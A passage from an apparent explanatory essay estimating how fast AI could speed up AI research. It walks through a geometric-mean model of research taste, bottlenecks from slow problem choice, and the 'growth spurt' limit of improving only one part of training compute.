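To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose overall taste is the equally weighted geometric mean of experimental judgment and problem choice, and experimental judgment doubles every 4.6 ECI points.

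| Problem choice doubles every | Overall taste doubles every |
|---|---|
| 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 15.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Never | 9.2 points |

If problem choice improves only as fast as experimental judgment did before December 2025, overall taste doubles every 7.1 points. That is close to the 8 points Kokotajlo had assumed, so most of the rise from 51% to 88% would probably disappear. If problem choice doesn't improve at all, the probability would fall below 51%. The equal weights are arbitrary, and giving problem choice less weight would reduce the effect.

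Slow problem choice could also limit speed directly. Suppose people need ten days to choose the question for the hundred-day project. If coding took no time and the project needed half as many rounds, the total would fall from 110 days to 35. Even with instant experiments, it would still take at least 10. But if people can choose questions fast enough and there are enough good ones, finishing four times as many projects could still produce four times as many useful results.

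Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within AI development, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. As AI repeatedly doubles that process's efficiency, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then 56.3, but never below 50. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures.

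The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that improve AI systems, so progress on easily checked tasks could accelerate while vision and taste lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues add that the benefits could later spread. For example, a system trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which could make research judgment much easier to train.
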